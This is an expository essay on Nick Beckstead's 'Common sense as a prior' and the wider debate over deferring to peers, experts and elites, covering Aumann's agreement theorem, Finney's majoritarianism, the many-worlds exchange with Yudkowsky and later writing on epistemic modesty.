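# Nick Beckstead's "Common sense as a prior" and deference to informed opinion about AI risk

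## The problem of disagreement and the setting of the essay

*Common sense as a prior* is an essay that the philosopher Nick Beckstead published in August 2013 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. It addresses what someone should believe when they find an argument convincing but notice that most capable people reject its conclusion or have never taken it seriously. Either side may be missing something. Patients who have read up on their own illness face this question, as do investors who think the market has a price wrong. In 2013 it was especially pressing for the few people who thought that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Beckstead's answer, very roughly, was to start from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would think and to depart from it only for reasons those people would accept.

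Philosophers and economists already had answers of their own, most of them in the language of probability.

### Credences, priors and evidence

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a homeowner has a credence of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, that a pipe is leaking behind the bathroom wall. Then a damp patch appears, which is six times as probable if there is a leak as if there is none. This factor of 6 is the patch's likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds by it gives 6 to 9, a credence of 0.4. A plumber then looks at the wall and judges that there is no leak. If plumbers who see such a patch give that verdict a quarter as often when there is a leak as when there is none, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and the odds drop to 6 to 36, a credence of about 0.14.

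The homeowner counted the plumber's opinion as evidence, just like the patch. Other people's beliefs are evidence in this sense, and people disagree about how much weight they should get. But if the plumber only glanced at the same patch and reasoned about it no better than the homeowner had, the plumber's opinion adds very little, and a homeowner who gives it full weight counts the patch twice.

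The homeowner's prior is the starting credence of 0.1, but "prior" also has a wider sense, which includes how much each possible piece of evidence should change a person's credence. Two homeowners who both start at 0.1 but disagree about what damp patches indicate have different priors in this wider sense. Beckstead uses the word in both senses. He calls a person's way of getting from evidence to conclusions their epistemic standards, and for an ideal reasoner these would amount to a prior in the wider sense.

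People also distinguish an inside view from an outside view. A homeowner taking the inside view studies this wall, its pipes and its patch, while one taking the outside view asks how often patches in similar houses have come from leaks. For a startling argument, taking the inside view means checking the premises, and taking the outside view means asking how people who believed startling arguments against expert opinion have usually fared. The outside view's answer depends heavily on which cases count as similar. The same person can often claim to belong both to "amateurs who think they have refuted the physicists", who have a very poor record, and to "careful people who looked where specialists had no reason to look", who have a better one.

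### Two diners and a crowd

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between epistemic peers, people about equally likely to judge a given question correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement takes its main example from David Christensen. Five friends at a restaurant agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. One works out in his head that each owes $43. Another, with just as good a record at this sort of arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now treat the two figures as about equally likely. On this "equal weight view", peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in a claim should each move to 0.5. They average their credences rather than their answers, so nobody has to believe that each share is $44.

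Much of the view's force comes from its independence condition, which allows a person to discount a peer's opinion only for reasons separate from the disagreement itself. A person may discount the friend's answer because she has drunk too much wine, but not because she got $45 when the answer is $43, since that assumes the point in dispute.

Defenders of the steadfast view reply that a person can sometimes reasonably keep a belief when a peer rejects it. Peter van Inwagen appealed to private evidence, an insight that one person has but cannot communicate. But the other person may have private evidence too. Richard Feldman imagined two people with equally good eyesight at a window, one of whom seems to see the dean standing in the quad while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience with the other, but both should still become less confident. Thomas Kelly's objection is harder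 to answer. He argued in 2005 that a peer's belief is a product of the shared evidence, so counting the belief alongside the evidence counts the evidence twice, as in the plumber example. But this helps only someone who has weighed the evidence correctly, and a peer's disagreement is a reason to doubt that they have.

The debate remains open. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, a recent defence of compromise between peers, Justin concedes that critics have already written the position's "obituary".

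Outside simple examples like the restaurant case, it is rarely clear who is a peer. The Encyclopedia suggests that this may matter less than it seems, since someone who cannot tell which of two people is heavier will act much as if they weighed the same. A bigger problem is that the two-person case gives no obvious rule for a whole population. *Epistemic modesty*, a later blog post, points out that if one equally able dissenter can lower a credence from 80% to 50%, the opinions of billions of people ought to outweigh any belief that goes against a consensus.

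Hal Finney, a programmer, proposed in *Philosophical Majoritarianism* (2007) that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgement. He argued that people should accept the majority opinion by default and depart from it only for very strong reasons. Finney represented opinions on a question as a bell curve, with the truth to one side of the peak. The people who would do better to keep their own view are those closer to the truth than the peak is, and they always make up less than half the curve. On a normal curve with the truth a quarter of a standard deviation from the average, they are about 19% of people. With the truth a full standard deviation away, they are about 48%, and following the majority loses most of its advantage. The argument is therefore good where people's errors cancel out, but weak where most people make the same mistake.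 It is also of little help to someone who has real evidence of being in the minority that does better.

Beckstead describes his proposal as closely related to two others, the equal weight view and Finney's philosophical majoritarianism. Unlike Finney, he looks to an elite instead of humanity at large, and he differs from both views in putting more weight on how people reason than on the opinions they hold. He also wants rough practical guidelines, whereas philosophers writing on peer disagreement tend to look for rules without exceptions.

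The idea of starting from common sense is much older than Beckstead's paper. In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan traced it to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who held, in modern terms, that priors should come from common sense. Suppose someone proves that A implies B, and B is absurd. The same proof shows that if B is false then A is false, so it is sensible to ask which is more obvious, that A is true or that B is false. On this account, common sense can be wrong, but it takes stronger common sense to overturn it. Beckstead does not cite Reid, and the two approaches are only partly alike, because Caplan has readers consult what seems obvious to them, while Beckstead wanted people to consult the standards of others.

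### The agreement theorems

A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) looks as if it should settle the matter. Suppose two people have the same prior but different private information, and after taking in that information they have credences q₁ and q₂ in some claim A. Aumann proved that if these credences are common knowledge between them, then q₁ = q₂. Common knowledge is a strong condition, requiring that each person knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their credences and trust each other can reach it. Knowing each other's credences is not enough, and Aumann gives an example with four possible states of the world in which one person stays at 1/2 and the other at 1/3, though each knows the other's credence.

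Aumann's proof represents a person's information as a division of all possible situations into cells, where the person can tell which cell they are in but not where in the cell. Let P be the set of situations consistent with everything that is common knowledge between the two people. P consists of whole cells from the first person's division, and in each of them that person's credence in A is q₁, since otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. The probability of A given P is a weighted average of the credences in these cells, so it is q₁. P also consists of whole cells from the second person's division, so by the same reasoning the probability of A given P is q₂. Because the two people share a prior, this is the same probability, and q₁ must equal q₂.

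Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and the other tails, so their credences that the next toss will come up heads are 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, the same figures could come from one toss or from four, and their credences may still differ after a single exchange. They then have to keep announcing revised credences until they match.

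Real people are nothing like this, but the result may not need so much idealisation. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) reviewed nearly three decades of work and concluded that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree, even without most of Aumann's other assumptions. The two people need not know each other's exact estimates, because if they are mutually aware that one estimate is at least as high as the other, the two must be equal. They need not be certain of what they commonly believe either, though the less confident they are, the further apart their estimates can be.

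They don't have to be perfect reasoners either. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, studied agents who share a common prior and want to follow the rules of probability but lack the computing power. If they agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a question only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. Private information about the world is irrelevant to that error. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that agents with a common prior can come close to agreement in a conversation of reasonable length.

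The assumption of common priors is the only one that cannot be relaxed. Two perfect reasoners with different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree indefinitely. Some theorists, following the economist John Harsanyi, think that rational people can differ only because their information differs. Others think priors are no more open to criticism than tastes are.

The LessWrong post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* examines Hanson's argument for the stricter position. Hanson argues that if one sister inherited optimism and the other pessimism by chance, neither has grounds to think her own temperament tracks the truth better, and both should correct for it. Wei Dai, a regular commenter on these questions, answered with the example of a robot whose programmer flips a coin to decide whether the robot will expect coins to land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The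 robot breaks no law of probability by keeping the prior it received, and Hanson offers no procedure for repairing it. Still, the intuition that something is wrong with the robot is strong.

Even a common prior may not guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman found that Aumann's proof also assumes, among other things, that it is common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that both update on it correctly. If any one of these assumptions is weakened, people with a common prior can still disagree while fully aware of each other's credences.

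These results therefore do not imply that a real person should defer, in the sense of adopting a view because others hold it rather than because their arguments are persuasive. If two people continue to disagree, some condition of the theorem has failed, but we cannot tell from the theorem which condition it was or which person failed to meet it. Aumann recognized this, noting that people who respect each other's abilities may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

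Agreement is also different from compromise. Suppose two coins have both landed heads, one of them fair and the other with a 60% chance of heads. Someone who has seen only the biased coin puts the chance of two heads at 0.5, and someone who has seen only the fair one puts it at 0.6. Once they exchange these figures, both raise their estimates to 1, whereas splitting the difference would have given 0.55.

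Although Finney was a majoritarian, he saw a problem with taking Aumann's theorem as a rule of conduct. In *Modesty in a Disagreeable World*, he retold the joke about a rabbi who tells each of two quarrelling neighbours that he is right. When the rabbi's wife objects that they cannot both be right, he tells her that she is right too. Someone who expects to agree with whichever partisan they meet next is in the rabbi's position, and is being irrational, since a rational person cannot foresee which way new information will push them. Finney concluded that long-standing partisans do not meet the theorem's conditions, and that people have to decide controversial questions on other grounds.

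Cowen and Hanson reach much the same conclusion. They suspect that most disagreement comes from people rating their own reasoning above other people's without evidence, even though those same people criticise this habit in others. But nobody can agree with everyone when other people disagree among themselves, and Cowen and Hanson admit they have "no general recipe".

A simpler difficulty for someone with an unpopular argument is that most of the capable people who disagree have never heard it. No one has exchanged credences with them, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the useful question is what they would think if they heard the argument.

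### LessWrong in 2013

Beckstead came to that question from moral philosophy. He had written his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers on the importance of the far future, and then went to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He later oversaw much of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's research and funding on global catastrophic risks.

Beckstead writes that many of the essay's ideas derive ultimately from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Beckstead made them more precise and systematic and added considerations for and against them. He also thanks Jonah Sinick, a LessWrong contributor, for conversations that led to the post, and quotes Sinick's advice to pay more attention to what successful people conclude than to the reasons they give.

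LessWrong's readers were a demanding audience for the proposal. The site had grown out of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Finney published his posts and where Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had argued about how far people should yield to those who disagree with them. Readers were familiar with Aumann's theorem and with several beliefs that most educated people would have found odd, including Yudkowsky's view that a sufficiently capable AI could wipe out humanity.

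Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, was another. According to *LessWrong and cryonics*, about a sixth of the site's veterans in a 2012 reader survey had signed up for it, a far higher rate than in the general population. Yet the veterans gave it a lower chance of working than newcomers did, so many of those who signed up presumably thought it was worth trying even though it was unlikely to work.

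Yudkowsky had also written a long series of posts defending the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Physicists had not settled on any interpretation. The site's readers leaned towards Yudkowsky's position but were much less certain of it than he was. In the *2011 Survey Results*, their median credence in many-worlds was 65%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 80%.

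Beckstead thought that knowing about Aumann's theorem misled some of these people. They would meet one very intelligent advocate of a strange view, remember that they ought to take disagreement seriously, and move towards the advocate's view. He thought they should instead consider the spread of opinion among trustworthy people everywhere. He counted himself a member of the community and believed that outsiders would take it more seriously if they knew more about it, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in "many of our more unusual views". Much of the long comment thread was about whether someone who is not a physicist could be more than 99% sure of many-worlds while the leading physicists remained divided.

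## Beckstead's proposal and the case for it

Beckstead's main recommendation in *Common sense as a prior* is to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they were trying to be accurate and had your evidence. To apply this, you find out what such people currently think about the question and work out what information and analysis you can offer them. Then you ask what they would think after considering that material, and adopt roughly that view.

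Beckstead's proposal can lead to a view that almost nobody holds. Suppose a doctor has read an unpublished trial of a drug that most of the profession thinks is useless. If other doctors would change their minds after seeing the trial, the doctor should already believe that the drug works. Someone who simply adopted the average opinion of elites would have to wait for the others to read it.

### A prior in two senses

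Beckstead calls an impartial combination of these people's epistemic standards "elite common sense." He wants readers to use it as a prior, both for their starting opinions and for how they update them.

Letting other people decide what counts as evidence is the much more demanding part. Yudkowsky at first read the proposal as a starting point from which people could update using their own judgment. Beckstead corrected him with an example. Suppose elites give a claim odds of 1 to 100, and you observe something you assign a likelihood ratio of 100. Updating on your own ratio would give you odds of 100 to 100, a credence of 50%. Beckstead allows this only if elites would also assign your observation a ratio of 100. If they would assign it 5, the odds become 5 to 100 and your credence should be about 5%.

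Nobody can write down the prior of a whole coalition, and Beckstead says he does no calculations with it. He uses it mainly as a way of thinking, and suggests treating its output as one model among several. He accepts that people also have to rely on their own judgement to work out how others reason, but points out that the same is true of any advice to adopt standards you do not already have.

### Whose standards count

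The coalition should consist of people who show clear signs of trustworthiness that many others would accept. Beckstead worries that the people who impress you personally will often share your strengths and blind spots. Some biases affect nearly everyone, but those that come from a family, a profession or a political group can cancel out only if the coalition reaches well beyond your own circle.

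Beckstead suggests signs such as IQ, success in business or academic life, respected intellectual achievements, and success in any competitive field that rewards accurate predictions and good decisions. He is not attached to this list, but he wants people to choose their signs in advance and stick to them, instead of adding new ones until they get the answer they want.

Choosing whose opinions to defer to involves a trade-off between how good the group is and how well you know what its members think. Beckstead could say fairly well what the 20 smartest people he has met would think, but they are few and probably too much like him. He could instead take the ten most-cited people in each of ten respected disciplines, 100 leading figures in business and 100 heads of state. That group would be better, but he would have little idea what most of them thought about most things. He settles on the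 top 10% of people with Ivy-League-equivalent educations, meaning degrees from the most selective universities, as a rough guide for his readers. He thinks the exact choice usually makes little difference, because most people would defer to those they consider more trustworthy anyway.

Beckstead has no settled method for combining the coalition's opinions, though he suspects that a straight average gives cranks too much weight. When one commenter saw this as conformism, Beckstead replied with an example in which 100 algorithms estimate the value of a share. If 99 of them return the market price and one returns 100 times that price, the average is about twice the market price. Nobody should believe that average, even if the outlier has been as reliable as the other algorithms.

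Specialists' opinions count to the extent that the elite would defer to them. These generally trustworthy people would defer to physicists, biologists and doctors on questions in their fields, give partial weight to economists and psychologists, and give less to sociologists and philosophers. The experts need not have any status themselves. When a commenter asked about choosing a garbage truck, Beckstead said that garbage collectors could well be the experts, since elites would defer to them after learning what they thought.

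### Conclusions, reasons and persuasion

Sinick advises giving people's conclusions more weight than their stated reasons. One example Beckstead gives in support, which he got second-hand from a book, is a folk remedy from Java for night blindness in children. Healers dripped the juice of roasted lamb's liver into the child's eyes. Researchers who doubted that this could do anything went to watch, and saw the healers feed the child the rest of the liver, which is rich in vitamin A. The healers did not regard the meal as part of the treatment. Someone who judged the remedy by the healers' explanation would have rejected a practice that worked.

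Explanations still matter to anyone who wants to improve on a practice. Once the researchers understood the remedy, they could see the eye drops were unnecessary. Beckstead makes a similar point about bedtime prayer. He thinks it does people good by making them grateful and reflective, and he has replaced it with a routine that serves the same purposes. He also quotes someone with an opposing view, the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio, who sought out the smartest critics he could find and cared only about their reasoning. Beckstead suspects that reasoning deserves more weight among people as formidable as those Dalio deals with. That may be true, but it is only a guess, and readers must still decide whether they are in Dalio's position.

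Beckstead's practical test of an unusual view is whether you can persuade a broad coalition of impressive people to accept it by rational means. He distinguishes this from winning arguments. If the world's smartest creationist debated an ordinary high school student who believed in evolution, the student would lose badly but should hardly change their mind. Each side has people who could beat the student, so the defeat is much weaker evidence about evolution than the spread of trustworthy opinion. People who win arguments should be careful for the same reason, since they may be in the creationist's position. It is also easier to tell whether you have convinced someone than whether you have beaten them, because both parties to an argument often think they won.

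Beckstead answers the objection that elites may share a bias that stops them from seeing a good point by arguing that this is seldom a problem. He says he has had very little difficulty convincing people that scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about a large harm hardly more than a small one, distorts their judgement. He makes a partial exception for entrenched religious and political views.

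### How strong are the supporting arguments?

Beckstead offers several arguments for the proposal, which he calls weak. Some concern the accuracy of groups. He cites a 1989 review by Clemen, which concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially, and work by the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme. The project compared ways to combine credences and found the lowest errors when it averaged them and then moved the result away from 0.5. This shift makes sense when people hold different evidence, because several people who each reach 70% on separate grounds may jointly have good reason for a credence above 70%. Beckstead says he has not reviewed these studies closely. One commenter noted that the forecasting research also found that brief training in probability made individuals more accurate, so improving people's reasoning helps as well as combining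 their forecasts.

He also appeals to the kind of mathematics behind Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, and each member independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority in the group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. If 100 of the 101 members copy the other one, the majority is no more reliable than that person. Beckstead concedes that the theorem's assumptions are "far from totally correct". He also remarks that most people defer to the more trustworthy, which is a reason to think the votes are far from independent.

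These arguments are strongest where many people have actually considered a question. But Beckstead's proposal often relies on what elites would think if they had your evidence. One person has to imagine those opinions, so that person's errors will affect all of them, however large the imagined coalition is. Trying to persuade real people is therefore much more important to the proposal than Beckstead suggests by treating it as a rule of thumb.

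The argument from culture does not depend on voting. Beckstead writes that a small group of very intelligent humans with no inherited culture would have little advantage over other animals in competing for resources. Humans dominate the planet because they accumulate ideas and procedures that no individual could have invented, and useful practices tend to spread. This is a good reason to respect what people have tried out over a long time, but a much weaker reason to respect opinions about matters nobody has experience of. Beckstead also offers slight evidence from Quora, a question-and-answer site. He looked at three questions there and found, as he had predicted, that he preferred the answers elites would give. He was the only judge, and he had little special knowledge of any of the three.

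Beckstead's better argument is that the reliability of elites matters only in comparison with your own. Suppose the 2008 financial crisis showed that people are much worse at pricing derivatives than anyone had thought. That would be no reason to trust your own prices more, unless you had grounds to think you were less prone to the error than the market. Similarly, "people are bad at philosophy" does not support your own philosophical hunches. A better case for departing from elite opinion would be that economists understand agricultural subsidies much better than most people do, that trustworthy people would agree if they saw the evidence, and that you know what economists think. He adds that, without special evidence, there seems to be no compelling reason to favour your own epistemic standards just because they are yours. The burden of proof is then on the dissenter, even if elites are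 rather unreliable.

### Objections and weak cases

Beckstead uses the same comparison to answer the objection that elites are often wrong. Markets often misprice assets too, but this helps an investor only if they can identify a particular mistake.

Others told him that the most successful people pay little attention to conventional wisdom. Beckstead agrees that they often do, and gives several explanations. They may be departing from common opinion in ways that elites would endorse if they had the same information. There is also a selection effect. The gamblers who won the most probably took the biggest risks, but so did those who lost the most. Similarly, people who ignore common sense are more likely to change the world, but also more likely to join cults or become crackpots. Finally, thinking for yourself builds good habits. He recommends tracking your own impression, based on the arguments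 alone, separately from the all-things-considered view you act on.

Beckstead thinks the framework is weakest in two kinds of case. The first is a bet against conventional wisdom with a large upside, little downside and a result within a tolerable time, as with many business ideas and scientific hypotheses. He thinks it may make sense to make a few of these bets even without being able to convince anyone else. But they conflict with the framework less than they seem to, because a founder can accept the elite's low estimate of success and still go ahead. If a venture costs 1 unit and returns 50 when it succeeds, a 5% chance of success is enough to justify it.

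The other, more serious weak case is subjects on which people are unwilling to consider arguments carefully with the aim of being accurate, which makes the persuasion test of little use. Beckstead mainly has religion and politics in mind. He is reassured by the idea that people try to be accurate when it is in their present interest, so that the framework fails mostly where accuracy matters less. This reassurance doesn't extend to questions whose consequences are distant or fall on others, and a commenter pointed out that Beckstead's own main subjects, charity and the long-run future, are of this kind. He granted that this was a consideration, but thought that GiveWell's success in persuading people with careful work on charities counted against it.

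Another commenter asked what to conclude when respected people "mostly just giggle" at a claim and refuse to discuss it. Beckstead suggested that they may not care about the outcome, may think the answer would not change any decision, or may see no promising way to find out more. They could have any of these reasons even if the claim were correct.

### The Blu-ray case

Wei Dai tested the proposal on BD+, a copy-protection system for Blu-ray discs. The industry had bought it from a reputable cryptography firm for several million dollars, by Dai's account. Several film studios cited BD+ as a reason for choosing Blu-ray over a rival format, and one analyst expected it to last ten years. Programmers got around it about a month after the first protected discs came out, although later versions sometimes took months to get around.

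Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately considered such systems close to hopeless, and that the executives had no way of learning this. The firm selling the system had no reason to tell them. Other consultants could not break it, and perhaps were embarrassed to add that someone with the right speciality probably could. If the executives would have read similar reports whether or not BD+ was weak, the reports had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly have changed their minds. Dai concluded that people should treat the elite opinion available to them as evidence for updating some other prior, but admitted that this makes it easy to explain away opinions one dislikes.

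Beckstead replied that the executives lacked access to expert opinion, which is different from elite common sense. They could still have asked a wide range of capable people what to expect, and should have been very modest about the answer. Dai thought those people would only have told the executives to hire consultants, which they had already done. Knowing some probability theory and the research on biases might have helped the executives more, by leading them to ask whether the reports could have come out differently.

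Yudkowsky objected that Beckstead seemed to change who counted as the elite from one example to the next. Beckstead had spoken of deferring to experts, but now that the experts were unavailable, he was recommending a poll of smart people in general. Yudkowsky feared that people would pick whichever group had turned out to be right, then accuse others of cherry-picking for doing the same. He himself would look for elite common sense about cryptography by asking Bruce Schneier, a prominent cryptographer. He would have been happy with a simpler rule of making your best guess about who the elites are and how far to trust them, then updating from there.

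The objection fails as a charge against Beckstead's handling of this case. His essay had already defined the coalition as generally trustworthy people, because their views are easier to find out than those of every specialist. He also accepted that they would have been wrong in this case, so he evidently didn't choose them for giving the right answer. But Yudkowsky had read the same essay and thought its rules pointed to Schneier more than to Ivy League graduates. If two careful readers can get different elites from the same rules, applying the rules takes a good deal of personal judgement.

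### Many worlds

Yudkowsky also asked what Beckstead's method implied about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and competing single-world interpretations, in which only one possible outcome of a quantum event happens.

Beckstead started from a poll at a conference on the foundations of quantum mechanics, in which 18% of 33 physicists had chosen many-worlds, giving odds of 18 to 82. He thought the arguments favoured many-worlds, and he had noticed that people who impressed him tended to accept it. He judged that together these considerations favoured many-worlds by between 5 to 1 and 30 to 1. Multiplying the starting odds by 5 gives 90 to 82, or 52%, and multiplying them by 30 gives 540 to 82, or 87%. He gave his credence as around 50–85%.

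Both the starting probability and the likelihood ratios in this calculation are shaky. A commenter observed that such polls came from small specialist meetings, and that the results seemed to depend on who had organised them. At a meeting organised by the physicist Max Tegmark, many-worlds got 19 of 52 votes, with most of the rest undecided or for none of the options. Starting from that share, the same likelihood ratios give 74% to 95%. The ratios were Beckstead's own, and they rested partly on people who impressed him personally, a group he tells others not to rely on. He acknowledged that these people shared his blind spots. He also said he was not sure what his framework implied here, and would not be surprised if it allowed little movement away from the physicists' opinions. If elites would rate his considerations at only 2 to 1, he should have ended up at about 30%.

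Beckstead thought an outsider could depart even slightly from physicists' opinion on the interpretation of quantum mechanics because physicists do not treat the question as central, and skill in physics helps less with it than with most of their work. By contrast, he would hardly have trusted his own view on a dispute between rival theories of quantum gravity.

Yudkowsky put the elite prior for single-world theories at about 40%, and his own credence after considering the arguments at less than 1%. That shift requires a likelihood ratio of at least 66 in favour of many-worlds, or about 450 from Beckstead's starting point. Yudkowsky argued that single-world theories have to add a process that removes every branch but one, and that there is no evidence for one.

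Jonah Sinick replied that great physicists had thought about the problem for nearly a century without agreeing. He argued that to be that confident, Yudkowsky had to believe some combination of three things: that most of them had never encountered his argument, that they had no comparable counterarguments, and that he was vastly more rational about this than they were. Sinick could see a case for 80–90% confidence, but going above 99% meant trusting a way of reasoning to be right in at least 99 of 100 similar disputes. Yudkowsky answered that the single-world theories did not work, and that good physicists could be bad at judging the simplicity of a theory. Some commenters who knew more physics thought he was overlooking technical problems. One of them argued that the case for many-worlds assumes that the equations of quantum mechanics are exactly linear, and that a future theory that includes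 gravity may not be.

Luke Muehlhauser, another participant, defended the general idea that an outsider can confidently reject what specialists believe. He said that someone who had heard the best arguments of many leading Muslim philosophers, and found them all bad, could reasonably conclude that the philosophers were wrong about Allah. Beckstead thought the comparison failed because trustworthy people would largely defer to physicists about quantum mechanics, but would not defer to those philosophers about whether God exists.

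Yudkowsky and Beckstead ended up disagreeing less about many-worlds than about their general theories. Yudkowsky said he was essentially content with a method that let someone moderately familiar with the arguments assign many-worlds a probability as high as 85%. He was less sure that Beckstead's essay had advocated this method.

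## Modesty in effective altruism and Yudkowsky's case against it

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Its members often reach conclusions that other donors find strange. In the comments on *Common sense as a prior*, a reader asked Beckstead where his framework conflicted with effective altruists' views. He answered that, other things being equal, it favoured being more sceptical of most philosophical arguments and of strategies for doing good that "seem weird" to most people. It also favoured giving more respect to the causes that top foundations choose and adjusting cost-effectiveness estimates further towards common sense. He wanted effective altruists to be more open about their reasoning and to test their unusual views on others. He did not defend these claims at the time, but hoped to discuss them later.

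Another commenter gave the example of a report on health priorities in poor countries that had made deworming look like the best use of money. A donor could have concluded from it that organisations paying for many other treatments were making a mistake. GiveWell then found an error in the cost-effectiveness estimate. The commenter thought such a donor would have given too little weight to other explanations, such as the possibility that specialists already knew the report was sloppy.

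Beckstead's framework did not always favour caution. Some people told him that improving the very long-term future would be overwhelmingly important if anyone could do it, but doubted that anyone could. He replied that better education or government would help later generations deal with their problems, and so should make the long-term future better in expectation. Ignoring these effects meant in practice treating them as close to zero, which he considered a strong claim and contrary to elite common sense. But elites might agree with him about this and still not choose where to give based on the far future, since the case for its overwhelming importance is the kind of philosophical argument he wanted people to doubt.

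Writers in the movement kept citing the essay for years, including in a 2014 post on an epistemology for effective altruism, a 2020 reading list on epistemic modesty and a 2021 guide to long-term planning. It is less clear whether the essay changed where anyone gave money.

### Lewis's stronger modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (October 2017) mentioned Beckstead's proposal as a weaker form of modesty and argued for "something much stronger". Lewis wrote that in virtually all cases the credences of a person's epistemic peers and superiors should dominate that person's own, and that the person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer.

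His main argument is from symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They discuss whether a tree is an oak until each knows all the other's reasons, and Adam still has a credence of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. Oliver has not seen the tree, but knows their credences and that they are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he should settle on 0.6. If they disagreed in the same way about 10,000 trees, he would make smaller errors by averaging their credences than by leaning towards one of them. Adam knows he is no more reliable than Beatrice, so he should move to 0.6 as well. The shape of the leaves does not give him a reason to stay higher, because he already took it into account in reaching 0.8 and would be counting it twice.

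By symmetry, Oliver should not favour Adam or Beatrice, but it doesn't follow that the right answer is exactly halfway between them. Lewis accepts that simple averaging does not quite work, and expects a more precise rule to give roughly the same results. He also argues that the benefit of averaging grows with the number of people. If their guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of the average is about a third of an individual's with 10 people, and a tenth with 100. Averaging, like Finney's majoritarianism, doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake.

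Lewis argues that experts' views should usually count for far more than an amateur's. He compares the amateur's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial. His practical rule is to find the plausible experts on a question and believe them if they agree. If they disagree, a person should have little confidence in any answer, even after studying the subject for months.

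Lewis and Beckstead are closest on new evidence. Both would have someone with an unpublished result predict what better-placed people would think after seeing it, though Lewis would discount the prediction because people overrate their own discoveries. They differ much more about arguments the experts already know. On the many-worlds question, Beckstead had moved far from the physicists' poll, partly because he found the arguments persuasive. Lewis's rule allows almost no such movement, and he lists many-worlds among the topics where he thinks effective altruists and rationalists are badly overconfident. He also defends modesty in theory as well as in practice, whereas Beckstead offered only rough guidelines.

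If everyone followed Lewis's rule and reported only the result, they would count some opinions twice. Suppose Adam's credence is 0.8, and Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing it. Charlie, whose own impression is 0.4, averages the three current figures and gets 0.6. The average of their original impressions is only about 0.53. Charlie's figure is higher because Adam's opinion has reached him both directly and through Beatrice. Lewis therefore recommends keeping two credences, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered", and acting on the second. The first is usually more useful to other people. Beckstead had already recommended tracking both, mainly because independent thinking builds good habits. Lewis adds that a community needs people to develop and argue for unpopular theories, and they can do this while accepting that they are probably wrong.

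Lewis thought effective altruists trusted their community's judgement too much over that of outside experts and, within the community, deferred too much to a few leaders. *Ingroup deference*, a later forum post, makes the related argument that if effective altruists held an unusual view from the beginning, learning this is a reason to move towards what people outside the movement think. People who joined because they already held the view did not learn it from the movement's research, so their agreement adds little evidence for it.

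Lewis found that only a minority of epistemologists, and of his more intelligent friends, accept anything like his view, so by his own rule he should probably give it up. He replies that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, and proposes being modest about everything except modesty. This may be the best available answer, but he makes this exception on his own judgement, and Yudkowsky's case against modesty is largely about exceptions of this kind.

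### When outsiders can know better

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book about when a person can expect to do better than established experts and institutions. It uses "modest epistemology" for a family of views that people should rarely trust their own reasoning over that of the majority, experts or recognised elites. The opening chapter gives Finney's majoritarianism as an extreme example. Neither that chapter nor the main chapter against modesty mentions Beckstead, so each argument has to be compared with his proposal separately.

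Yudkowsky begins with markets. A $20 bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down, since otherwise somebody would have taken it. Similarly, anyone who notices that a heavily traded share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which corrects the price, so an amateur who thinks they have spotted such a mistake should doubt themselves. But this reasoning depends on people having an incentive to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate when its incentives leave achievable improvements unmade, and an outsider may well see a real mistake in such a system.

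Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating far too little money. Investors who agreed could sell Japanese shares, but that did not change the policy, and the bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. The mistake could therefore continue even though many people had noticed it. A friend asked Yudkowsky how he could claim to know better than the bank. Less than a month later the bank, under a new governor, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3% in real terms.

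Growth right after a policy change is weak evidence that the policy caused it. One reader of *Inadequate Equilibria* also doubted that the Bank of Japan had done so badly before. From 1992 to 2007, output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year in Japan, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and Japanese unemployment never went above 5.6%. Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked and acknowledges that Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank.

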